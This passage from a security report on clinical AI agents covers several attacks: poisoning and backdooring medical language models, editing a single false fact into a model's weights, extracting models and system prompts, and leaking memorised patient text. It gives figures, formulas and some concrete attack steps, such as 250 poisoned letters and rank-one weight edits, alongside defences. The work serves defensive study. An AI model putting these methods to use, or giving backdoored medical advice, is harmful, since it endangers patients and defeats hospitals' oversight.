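In another scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, a group sends fake patients with scripted symptoms to real appointments. An AI scribe writes up each visit, and the notes later become training data. The researchers estimate that the attack would cost $50,000 to $200,000, and they give the scenario their lowest confidence rating because it has no precedent. All eight of their scenarios are projections, not documented incidents.

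Hospitals and vendors may also pay outside companies to write or label examples. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which proposes a backdoor for language models in general, assumes this kind of attacker. The supplier contributes a small part of the fine-tuning data but can't control the training or see users' later questions. It writes both the inputs and the target answers, so it can choose a trigger and the response to it.

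The last route is the base model. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that an attacker who puts a tampered model file in a public repository can implant a backdoor without accessing the hospital's systems. Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe PoisonGPT, an earlier demonstration in which researchers edited an open model to spread misinformation and published it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hospitals that fine-tune a downloaded model and share the result could unknowingly pass on any tampering.

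### Vaccines, drugs and unnecessary scans

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model is fine-tuned on harmful medical answers. They used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. GPT-4 summarised the notes, cutting their average length from 4,042 tokens to 696. The researchers used 1,000 summaries for training and 200 for testing.

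The models had three tasks: to say whether the patient should get a Covid-19 vaccine, to suggest a diagnosis and medicine, and to list the tests the patient needed. The attacks were designed to make them argue against the vaccine, recommend ibuprofen together with warfarin, and order ultrasound, CT, X-ray and MRI scans whether or not the patient needed them. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding.

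The researchers compared two attacks. In the first, they added a malicious instruction to the prompt, as a dishonest company could do if it built an app on someone else's model and hid the prompt from users. In the second, they fine-tuned models on the harmful answers from the first attack, with the malicious instruction removed from the prompts, so the models learned to give harmful answers to ordinary questions. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on clean answers.

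The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation for the test patients.

| Recommendation | Original model | Malicious prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 93.5% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.1% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
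| X-ray | 60.2% | 89.6% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because fine-tuning on clean answers also changed the model. Poisoning lowered vaccine recommendations from 99.5% to 20.4% and raised recommendations of the dangerous combination from almost no patients to three in five.

GPT-4o was the most resistant of the eight models on both tasks. After poisoned fine-tuning, the other seven recommended the vaccine to between 1% and 13% of patients and the dangerous combination to between 74% and 95%. Newer models were not reliably safer. Llama-3.3-70B recommended the combination to 94.5% of patients, and the older Llama-2-70B recommended it to 80.6%.

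Poisoned fine-tuning can compromise a model that follows instructions too poorly for prompt injection to work reliably. The malicious prompt made PMC-Llama-13B, a medical model, recommend the dangerous combination to only 11.4% of patients, apparently because the model was poor at following instructions of any kind. Poisoned fine-tuning raised the figure to 74.1%.

The poisoned models' outputs also included reasons for their advice. Output advising against the vaccine described how the vaccine might worsen the patient's condition, which is harder for a reader to dismiss than a bare refusal. Poisoned models also recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

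These models gave harmful advice about any patient, without a trigger, so this was not a backdoor in the sense used here. The researchers also assume a very powerful attacker, who fine-tunes a model and distributes it, and the main results appear to come from models fine-tuned only on harmful answers. This is good evidence of what a dishonest supplier could do, but it doesn't show what the employee of the outside clinic could achieve with a few letters.

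#### How the poisoned share changed the results

Yang and colleagues also varied the proportion of poisoned examples in the training data. Raising it strengthened the attack on every task, and there was no sign that a small amount was enough. The effect levelled off at about 75% poisoned examples (roughly 750 of 1,000 notes) for CT scans and X-rays, but kept growing with the proportion for vaccines and ultrasound.

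This roughly matches the calculation with 900 clean and 100 false answers. The training questions always had the same wording, and nothing in the records showed which answer to give, so the clean and poisoned examples contradicted each other. Small amounts of poison affected GPT models less than Llama-2 models, possibly because the GPT models had more medical knowledge before fine-tuning. Size alone didn't help, since Llama-2-70B was about as easy to poison as Llama-2-7B.

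#### Medical exams did not reveal the attack

A hospital might test a new model on standard medical questions before using it. The researchers ran this kind of test on GPT-4o with three well-known question sets. Each cell gives the accuracy after clean fine-tuning, then after poisoned fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 81.9%, 78.9% | 73.6%, 69.9% | 64.3%, 62.3% |
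| Drugs | 80.8%, 80.2% | 73.1%, 71.7% | 67.7%, 61.2% |
| Tests | 80.2%, 81.5% | 72.4%, 72.7% | 61.6%, 64.3% |

Most scores barely changed, and the model that ordered unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three collections. The exception was a 6.5-point drop on PubMedQA for the drug task, which is about three times its standard error and so probably not due to chance. A hospital would be unlikely to notice this drop, because the resulting score of 61.2% is close to the 61.6% that a clean model got on the same questions after fine-tuning on a different task.

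### Editing one fact in a finished model

Weight editing doesn't need any training notes. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts by changing a single layer of a model. The altered part contains about 1.1% of the model's weights (called parameters elsewhere in this section), or about 66 million weights in a model with 6 billion.

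The method treats the layer as a store of associations. The layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers, k, by a grid of weights, W, and passes on the result. If k represents "insulin is a treatment for", the result Wk helps the model continue with "high blood sugar". Suppose the attacker has worked out a different result, v, that would lead to "low blood sugar". A simplified version of the edit is:

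W′ = W + u·kᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) ÷ (k·k)

With the new weights, the input k produces exactly v. For any other input x, the result changes by u multiplied by k·x, which measures how much x resembles k. When x is unrelated to k, k·x is zero and the result stays the same. The attacker can therefore reverse one fact without changing most others.

Han and colleagues tested this on 1,025 medical facts. After the edits, the false completion became much more probable and the true one less probable, even when the researchers rephrased the prompt. The models also built on the false facts in longer answers. Nitroprusside treats high blood pressure, but a model edited to say that it treats high blood sugar repeated the false claim in different contexts.

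The edits did not change the models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity test covers thousands of sentences, so one false fact about insulin hardly affects the result.

The results on exam questions are less clear. Editing Llama-3-8B with false statements related to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam changed 36.0% of its answers. A changed answer is not necessarily the one the attacker wanted, and some of the original answers were presumably wrong.

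Das and colleagues fine-tuned BioGPT on 65,000 Mayo Clinic notes about breast cancer, then compared weight editing with poisoned fine-tuning as ways to make it name the wrong drug, such as mesna instead of Tylenol for pain. Both attacks worked to some extent, but poisoned fine-tuning produced more fluent answers. This is early evidence, because BioGPT is a small model based on the design of GPT-2 and the test began with only 44 questions, which the researchers expanded by adding synonyms.

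An attacker can poison data without seeing the model. Editing the model's weights requires the model file, which is easy to get for an open model but would take a break-in for a commercial one.

### Why the published quantities differ so much

Research on pretraining has produced much smaller numbers than 75%. AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put false medical text into The Pile, a large public dataset, and trained models on it. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation, which took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at that level of poisoning.

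The researchers estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker must poison the same share of the training data, 0.001%, regardless of its size. Here that share is 20 million tokens, at about 500 tokens per article.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, challenged this assumption for backdoors. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

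The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. Both models behaved normally without the trigger.

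| Experiment | Stage | Amount the attacker changed | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.001% of tokens, about 2,000 articles | Somewhat more harmful medical text, no trigger |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Up to all 1,000 notes, with some effects levelling off near 75% | Harmful advice about most patients, no trigger |
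| Han and colleagues | After training | 1.1% of weights | One false fact |

These figures don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. The 1.1% is a share of the finished model's weights, not of its training data, so it doesn't mean that an attacker has to corrupt 1.1% of a hospital's notes.

The results of Souly's team and Yang's team differ mostly because of the trigger. Documents without the trigger do little to counteract a backdoor, so its success depends on how many poisoned examples the model has seen. In the Yang team's experiment, every clean answer counteracted the poisoned ones. Yang's team also sought a much larger change. Making a model oppose vaccines for four patients in five is harder than making a few percent more of its answers harmful, as Alber's attack did.

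Alber's attack also had no trigger, but its 0.001% is a share of all the text in the dataset, most of which has nothing to do with vaccines. If one token in 10,000 came from text about vaccines (an invented figure), the dataset would contain 10 million such tokens, and one million poisoned tokens would be about a tenth of the training text on the subject. In Yang's data, every example for the vaccine task was about vaccines, so the poisoned share of the task was also the poisoned share of the relevant text.

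#### From a share to a number of notes

The table gives each published figure as a number of discharge letters for two hypothetical hospitals, one that fine-tunes its agent on 20,000 letters and one that uses 100,000.

| Figure | 20,000 letters | 100,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% of the data | 0.2 letters | 1 letter |
| 250 documents | 250 letters, or 1.25% | 250 letters, or 0.25% |
| 75% of the data | 15,000 letters | 75,000 letters |

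The pretraining share in the first row would amount to a fifth of a letter in the hospital's data, so the hospital can't apply it there. Almost no one except the person who assembles the dataset could carry out the attack in the third row. The second row is the most worrying, because a doctor who writes ten discharge letters a day could produce 250 in five weeks, and collecting more letters from other doctors would probably not weaken their effect much.

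No one knows whether 250 letters would be enough. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents in pretraining data could make a model produce gibberish, and they warn that more complicated behaviour may need more. Abtahi and colleagues write that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of the size of the dataset. This is a reasonable warning, but it extends results from other settings to hospitals, and no one has yet shown that the same range applies to a dangerous prescription. These results suggest that a hospital should worry about hundreds of bad examples from one source, even when they are a tiny share of the total.

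The trigger also determines how many patients an attack can reach. A trigger made of nonsense words would harm almost nobody, because doctors don't type them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors that respond to a topic instead of an exact phrase. If the topic were warfarin, every ordinary question about warfarin would set off the backdoor. But the training data would also contain many honest answers about warfarin, so the attacker would lose some of the advantage of a rare trigger.

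### Does later training remove the poison?

A hospital that downloads a poisoned base model will usually train it further, which might weaken the attack. Fine-tuning on a small amount of trusted data greatly weakened backdoors in imaging classifiers, but the evidence for language models is mixed.

When Souly and colleagues continued training some of their poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. In another test, their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, so they have not shown that text planted on a web page can create a backdoor in a finished product.

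Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors persisted through all three main methods developers use to make models safe. The researchers had deliberately inserted the backdoors during fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues note that this research used larger models and a different kind of safety training than their own. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove backdoors from a model it doesn't trust.

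Further training could even activate an attack. The survey of fine-tuning security lists a method that alters a model's parameters before release so that a backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. A hospital that tested such a model before fine-tuning it would not find the backdoor, so it should repeat its security tests afterward.

### Ways to find a poisoned model

#### Before training

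The simplest check is to read the data, but people may not recognise plausible false statements. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, the separate team that poisoned stores of X-rays and reports, asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the false texts in a pool of 200. The students' average F1 score was 0.49 out of 1 when 20 of the texts were false, and 0.09 when only 2 were. Those texts were written for retrieval, but someone reviewing 20,000 training letters would face the same task on a larger scale.

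Records of where the data came from may be more useful. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers who train on a hospital's notes document which systems the notes came from and which dates they cover. A hospital could also limit how many examples it accepts from any one doctor, clinic or contractor. A limit of 50 letters per source would force an attacker who needs 250 to control at least five sources. For a downloaded model, the hospital can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists. This reveals tampering during distribution but not poisoning by the publisher.

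#### Looking at the weights

Yang, Jin and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning in the weights of Llama-3.3-70B models they had fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. This common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two much smaller grids of numbers, A and B, whose product is added to them. The largest values in A and B tended to be higher in models trained on more poisoned data.

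They then tried to undo the attack by shrinking the values:

x′ = x · (1 − α · e⁻ˣ)

Here x is a weight and α sets the strength, which was at most 0.016. The best result was for X-rays, where the attack success rate fell from 100% to 72%. The method was less effective against the attacks that were strongest to begin with. It is also unclear why it worked, since e⁻ˣ is close to 1 for weights near zero, so the formula removes less than 2% of each one.

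Large weights are a sign of poisoning only when compared with the weights of clean models. The researchers had clean models, but a hospital that buys one finished model doesn't know how large its weights should be.

#### Rewording the question

The same team had GPT-4o paraphrase each prompt before the poisoned model read it. This lowered the success rate of the fine-tuning attack by an average of 42.7% on GPT-4o and 16.9% on Llama-3.3-70B. A hospital could also test a model by asking it the same question in several ways and looking for answers that disagree.

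The models had seen each question in exactly the same words throughout training, and the main tests reused those words. The wording had evidently become part of what the models learned, almost like an accidental trigger. Doctors phrase questions in many different ways, so the headline figures, including the 20.4% for vaccines, may overstate how often this attack would work in a clinic.

An attacker can easily fix that weakness by including paraphrased questions in the poisoned training data. When the researchers did this, rewording lowered the success rate by only 10.5% on GPT-4o and slightly raised it on Llama-3.3-70B.

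#### Checking the answers

A hospital can also check the model's answers without knowing how the attacker poisoned it. Yang, Jin and colleagues tested another language model, GPT-4, as the judge and report that it told clean answers from malicious ones with an accuracy below 1%. Guessing would get about half right, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 accepted nearly all the malicious answers.

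Alber's team checked answers against a knowledge graph of medical facts. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that this caught 91.9% of the malicious content that poisoned models produced in a simulation. The warfarin answer would fail such a check if the graph recorded the interaction. The figure doesn't include false alarms, which matter just as much to a busy doctor. A graph is better suited to checking general facts than advice about one patient. It could flag ibuprofen with warfarin, but it would be hard to use for checking whether somebody with a particular history needs a CT scan.

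Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and investigating cases where they disagree. They describe the design as unvalidated and have not worked out its cost. The design would help most when the models come from separate developers, because several products built on the same poisoned base model could all give the same wrong answer.

### Why a backdoored classifier is easier to test

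The chest X-ray attack by Nwadike's team also needed poisoned training data, but each X-ray had a recorded diagnosis, so the researchers could count the wrong answers. Fixed labels also help detect poisoning. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines two detection methods for imaging models and tests them at three poisoning rates. One of them, activation clustering, takes all the training images with the same label and checks whether the network's internal responses to them fall into two separate groups, which can happen when one group carries a trigger. Free-text discharge letters have no such labels, so they can't be grouped this way.

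| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access and skill | Success | Patients reached by one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a classifier | Training images and their labels | Access to the training data | Chosen label when the trigger is present | Everyone whose image carries the trigger |
| Backdoor in a language model | Some training examples, perhaps a few hundred | Ability to write target answers, some medical knowledge | Chosen advice when the trigger is present | Everyone whose record or question contains the trigger |
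| Poisoning without a trigger | A large share of the examples on one subject | Control of the dataset or the fine-tuning | Harmful advice more often | Everyone who needs advice on that subject |
| Weight editing | One layer of the finished model | The model file, programming | A false fact | Everyone whose question involves that fact |

Advice about a patient often has no single correct answer. Before any attack, the models in the experiment by Yang, Jin and colleagues gave different advice about the Covid-19 vaccine. GPT-4 recommended it to every test patient, and Llama-2-70B to only 8%. When Llama-2-70B advised against the vaccine, it often gave reasons that could be valid for someone seriously ill, such as a weakened immune system. If an agent recommended the vaccine to 20% of a hospital's patients, the hospital couldn't tell from that number alone whether somebody had poisoned the agent.

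The researchers could detect the poisoning because they had a clean version of the same model. A hospital could make a similar comparison by fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on letters from a small group of doctors it trusts, then testing both copies on the same 200 cases. A difference as large as that between 99.5% and 20.4% would be obvious. The test would not reveal a backdoor that responds only to letters from one clinic unless some of the 200 cases came from that clinic. It would also not reveal poisoning in the base model, because both copies would have the same fault.

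## Model extraction and the recovery of training data

An attacker can also use an agent to obtain something its vendor or hospital meant to keep private, without changing a letter, a guideline or a training example. Security researchers call several different attacks of this kind "extraction", and the table separates four of them.

| What the attacker recovers | What they have afterwards | Who may suffer |
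|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A second model that answers much like the original | The vendor, and patients if the attacker prepares other attacks on the copy |
| Parameters | Some of the numbers inside the model | The vendor |
| Memorised training text | Sentences from the letters a developer trained the model on | The patients those letters describe |
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions | The vendor, and patients if the instructions help someone write a better prompt injection |

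Model extraction copies a model's behaviour or parameters, while training-data extraction recovers text the model memorised during training. Training-data extraction also differs from making an agent open a patient's record through a tool. A hospital can prevent the agent from opening the record by withdrawing its access, but this doesn't remove anything the model has memorised.

### Copying an agent from its answers

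Suppose a rival company wants to copy the hospital's warfarin agent. It could do so in four steps:

1. The company writes several thousand fictional referral letters, each with a question a doctor might ask.
2. It sends them to the agent through an ordinary account and saves the answers.
3. It fine-tunes an open model, using each letter and question as the input x and the agent's answer as the target y.
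4. It compares the copy with the agent on new letters, then writes more letters about the subjects on which they disagree.

Training the copy uses the same loss formula as the fine-tuning in the previous section, except that the agent, not a doctor, wrote the target answers. So the copy learns the agent's mistakes along with its good advice.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when the owner of the original model has not agreed to it.

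The answers can be very cheap. Suppose each letter and question contains 2,000 tokens and each answer contains 800. The vendor charges $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. These prices are assumptions, since real ones vary by model and contract. One exchange then costs:

2,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 800 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.01 + $0.02 = $0.03

The company could collect 10,000 answers for $300. A doctor taking ten minutes per answer would need almost 1,700 hours to write that many. If the vendor charges a flat monthly fee, the extra questions cost nothing until the account reaches a usage limit.

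### A radiology model copied with everyday photographs

In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker with no X-rays could use ordinary photographs to copy a model that reads X-rays. Their target was CheXagent, an open model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The simulated attacker could send it images and read the reports, but could not see its parameters or the probabilities it assigned to words.

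When CheXagent received everyday photographs, it produced short, repetitive reports that rarely mentioned a disease. A copy trained on these reports would learn very little about abnormal X-rays, so the researchers attacked in several rounds. They first sent 500 photographs and trained their own model on the resulting reports. They then had an open language model write descriptions of normal and abnormal chest X-rays, and computed a change to each photograph that would move their own model's output towards one of those descriptions.

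The researchers did this with the one-step method by Goodfellow and colleagues, described in the imaging section. The changes also affected CheXagent, which generated a report of an enlarged heart and low lung volumes from one altered photograph of a mushroom. The researchers added the new reports to their training data and repeated the process up to a total of 1,500 queries, which would cost $45 at the assumed three cents each.

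The table shows how well each model's reports matched radiologists' reports on two collections of real X-rays. The score compares the findings in the reports and the relations between those findings, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, the original | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS, a general model, before copying | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS after an older copying method | 12.5 | 14.0 |
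| IDEFICS after the new method | 15.6 | 19.4 |
| Altered CheXagent before copying | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Altered CheXagent after the new method | 18.7 | 25.8 |

The copy based on IDEFICS reached about three quarters of the original's score on both collections. The higher scores in the last row are weaker evidence of a threat because the attacker in that test started with CheXagent itself. The researchers had replaced its medically trained language component with an ordinary one, but the rest of the model apparently retained its X-ray training, which a real attacker wouldn't normally have.

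The original model's scores were also low, so even a perfect copy would not be good at radiology. Shen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a copy to develop attacks on the original, but they did not test this or any defences.

### Copying on an industrial scale

The best evidence that companies copy language models through their public interfaces comes from AI laboratories that say their own models were copied. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. At three cents each, 16 million exchanges would cost $480,000, though exchanges about programming are often much longer than the warfarin example.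 Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google also said in February 2026 that others had copied their models. Google described a case with 100,000 queries.

The numbers grew during the year. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic says the campaign used a fixed instruction to make Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. This text is valuable for training because it contains the steps as well as the answer.

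The US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

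Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, because much of the evidence consists of the laboratories' own records of accounts and traffic. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory has at least one problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The general claim of large-scale copying is much better supported than the details of who copied which model.

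These campaigns mainly targeted programming, tool use and reasoning, not clinical advice. They show that someone with enough accounts can collect a very large number of answers, but they are not evidence that anyone has copied a hospital's agent. Someone who wanted to copy only a hospital agent's warfarin advice would need far fewer answers than someone copying a general assistant.

### Recovering part of a model's parameters

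A copy trained on a model's answers imitates the model without having the same parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could also recover some of a commercial language model's actual parameters. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

Before a language model chooses its next token, its last layer computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

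z = W·g

Here g is a list of h numbers that the earlier layers computed from the text, W is a grid of weights, and z is the list of scores. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h may be only a few thousand. The scores therefore follow a pattern that an attacker can find.

Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens. One question gives the scores (1, 2, 3, 4), and another gives (3, 1, 4, 7). A third gives (5, 5, 10, 15), which is twice the first list plus the second. Every new list will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker learns that h is 2. The attacker can also recover W from the lists, except for an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

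Commercial interfaces did not show the scores of all tokens, but some gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise any token's score. Carlini and colleagues pushed a few tokens at a time into the top five until they had worked out every token's score.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
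| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed that the recovered sizes were correct. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the two larger models. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

This work is now mainly of historical interest for clinical agents. The attack recovered only one layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. It also required raising or lowering the scores of individual tokens, a feature that a doctor's chat window does not need. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other isolated parts that researchers have recovered from language models, including prompts and the method for choosing each token, but none amounts to a complete model.

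### Recovering the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest of the four to recover, because the software places it in the model's context before every exchange and the model can repeat it like any other text there. Mindgard's testers recovered the system prompt of Heidi's scribe. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which a multi-turn conversation, designed to exploit models' tendency to comply with users, raised the average success rate across ten models from 17.7% to 86.2%.

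A model asked for its system prompt can invent a plausible one. An attacker can check for this by asking in several new conversations, since the real instructions should come back in nearly the same words each time.

The harm depends on what the prompt contains. If the warfarin agent's prompt contains only formatting instructions for notes, a rival learns a little about the product. If it lists the agent's tools and the orders that need approval, an attacker can imitate that wording in a referral letter. If it includes a password, anyone who recovers the prompt can use it. Goh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping passwords, access keys and patient data out of system prompts. This takes little effort and works even if the model reveals the whole prompt.

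### Patient text that a model has memorised

A language model fine-tuned on discharge letters learns general patterns, such as how doctors describe a heart attack. It may also memorise particular sentences. An attacker could then type the beginning of a letter and get the rest back, including details about a real patient.

Proving that a model has revealed its training data takes some care. If a tester types "The patient takes warfarin for" and the model adds "an irregular heartbeat", it may have produced the most common reason for taking warfarin. The answer could be true of a patient in the training data without revealing anything the model learned from that patient's letter.

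To separate memorised facts from facts a model can infer, a tester can train two versions of the model, one with the patient's letter and one without it. The test then compares how likely each version is to produce the true detail:

M = P(detail | trained with the letter) − P(detail | trained without the letter)

These numbers are invented to show how the test works.

| Detail in the letter | With the letter | Without the letter | M |
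|---|---|---|---|
| Takes warfarin for an irregular heartbeat | 82% | 80% | 2 points |
| Had a liver transplant at 19 | 35% | 1% | 34 points |
| The patient's phone number | 20% | almost 0% | 20 points |

The first detail is by far the easiest to extract from the model, but the model would have produced it even without memorising it. The phone number appears less often and is the clearest case of memorisation, because no one could infer it from medical knowledge.

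Training a second model for every letter would be too expensive, so testers can leave a random group of letters out of training and compare the model's results on those letters with its results on the rest. They can also plant invented details in the training data, such as a random nine-digit number beside a fictional name. A model that had never seen the number would have a one in a billion chance of guessing it. Lee, Banerjee and Lee similarly put marker strings in synthetic records to see what agents looked up.

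A realistic test should also limit what the attacker knows. If a model continues a letter correctly only after it receives the first 200 words, the attacker must already have most of the letter. A model that gives the same details in response to a name and date of birth is much more dangerous, because an employer or a former partner may know both. The attacker also needs a way to tell real details from invented ones, since a language model can produce a convincing phone number that belongs to nobody.

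Much less is publicly known about how often clinical models reveal memorised text than about how to copy the models. Goh and colleagues warn that language models can disclose health records, but the experiment they cite used instructions on malicious web pages to recover earlier conversations. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* treats leaking health records as one of attackers' three main goals, and in its simplified example the attacker reaches them through prompt injection. In both cases the exposed text comes from outside the model's parameters.

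No single published rate of memorisation would apply to every hospital, because memorisation depends on the size of the model, how many times training repeats the data, and how often the same sentence appears in the data. Clinical notes increase the risk because doctors copy paragraphs from one note to the next, so a patient who spends a month in hospital may have the same unusual history in 30 notes. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters therefore needs to test that model for memorisation.

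An attacker may not need the exact words of a training record to cause harm. If a model was fine-tuned only on letters from an HIV clinic, answers showing that a particular person's letter was in the training data could reveal that the person was probably a patient there.

### Is extraction only a commercial problem?

Model extraction can be a patient safety problem if the attacker obtains patient information, if the copy helps someone attack the original, or if someone treats patients with the copy. Otherwise, it could reasonably be treated as a contract dispute, because a stolen copy doesn't change the original agent. The hospital's patients get the same advice as before, and only the vendor loses money.

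The assumption about patient information is false for training-data extraction, since the memorised text is about patients. It is more plausible for copying, because the rival company in the example wrote all its letters itself. But copiers sometimes use other people's conversations. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent their own users' conversations to Claude and used the answers as training data. Many of these conversations came from customers of services that route requests to different models, and they contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period.

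None of those reports identifies hospital data, but a clinic could be exposed in the same way. If its scribe used a cheap routing service, the service's operator could save the consultations and sell them as training data. The clinic would have no sign that anything was wrong because its notes would look normal.

Whether a copy of the model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. With a good copy, the employee of the outside clinic could test a hundred versions of the letter on it at home and send only the one that worked best. This practice could matter because the defence by Sakib and colleagues was much weaker against an attacker who could revise the false passage after seeing each answer.

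In that test, however, the attacker had several attempts and got feedback from the real system. A version that works on a copy may fail on the original. If the hospital's agent uses an open model, the attacker can practise more easily by downloading the same model. Copying helps most when the vendor has kept the model private and fine-tuned it in a way that changes how it responds to false statements.

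The last assumption, that nobody will treat patients with the copy, is probably the least likely to hold over time. A company copies a clinical agent to sell something. A copy that reached three quarters of the original's score, like the one based on IDEFICS, could still write fluent reports, and a clinic might not notice that the reports missed more disease. Any clinical testing by the vendor would apply only to the original.

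Anthropic argues that safeguards against misuse don't transfer to copies of its models. Those safeguards mainly cover risks such as weapons and hacking, so its argument is only indirect evidence about medicine. A copy would learn to warn about bleeding if the answers it was trained on included that warning. It might not learn to refuse dangerous requests that the copier never sent to the original model, and it would lack any filters the vendor ran outside the original.

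Recovering a model's last layer is a commercial problem with no known effect on patients. Most copying disclosed so far is also a commercial problem, since nobody has linked a copied model to an injured patient. When attackers recover memorised text, however, the patient is the main victim, even if the vendor loses nothing. The idea that attackers will use stolen clinical models to rehearse attacks is plausible but untested.

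### Why an agent is harder to copy than a classifier

A classifier that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays returns one of two labels, while an agent may return several paragraphs, every token of which is a training example for the copy. This helps the attacker, but the copy also has much more to learn. Shen and colleagues point out that only some of the words in a radiology report carry medical information, whereas every label from a classifier is useful. They also cite an earlier experiment that copied a classifier for diabetic eye disease using ordinary photographs, without any of the extra steps needed to copy CheXagent.

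| Target | What one query returns | What a copy would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | One or a few labels, perhaps with confidence scores | Little, if its labels match the original's |
| Model that writes X-ray reports | A paragraph of text | Accuracy on findings that the copier's queries did not bring out |
| Clinical agent | Text based on the record, retrieved passages and tool results | The guideline store, the memory, the tools and the permission to use them |

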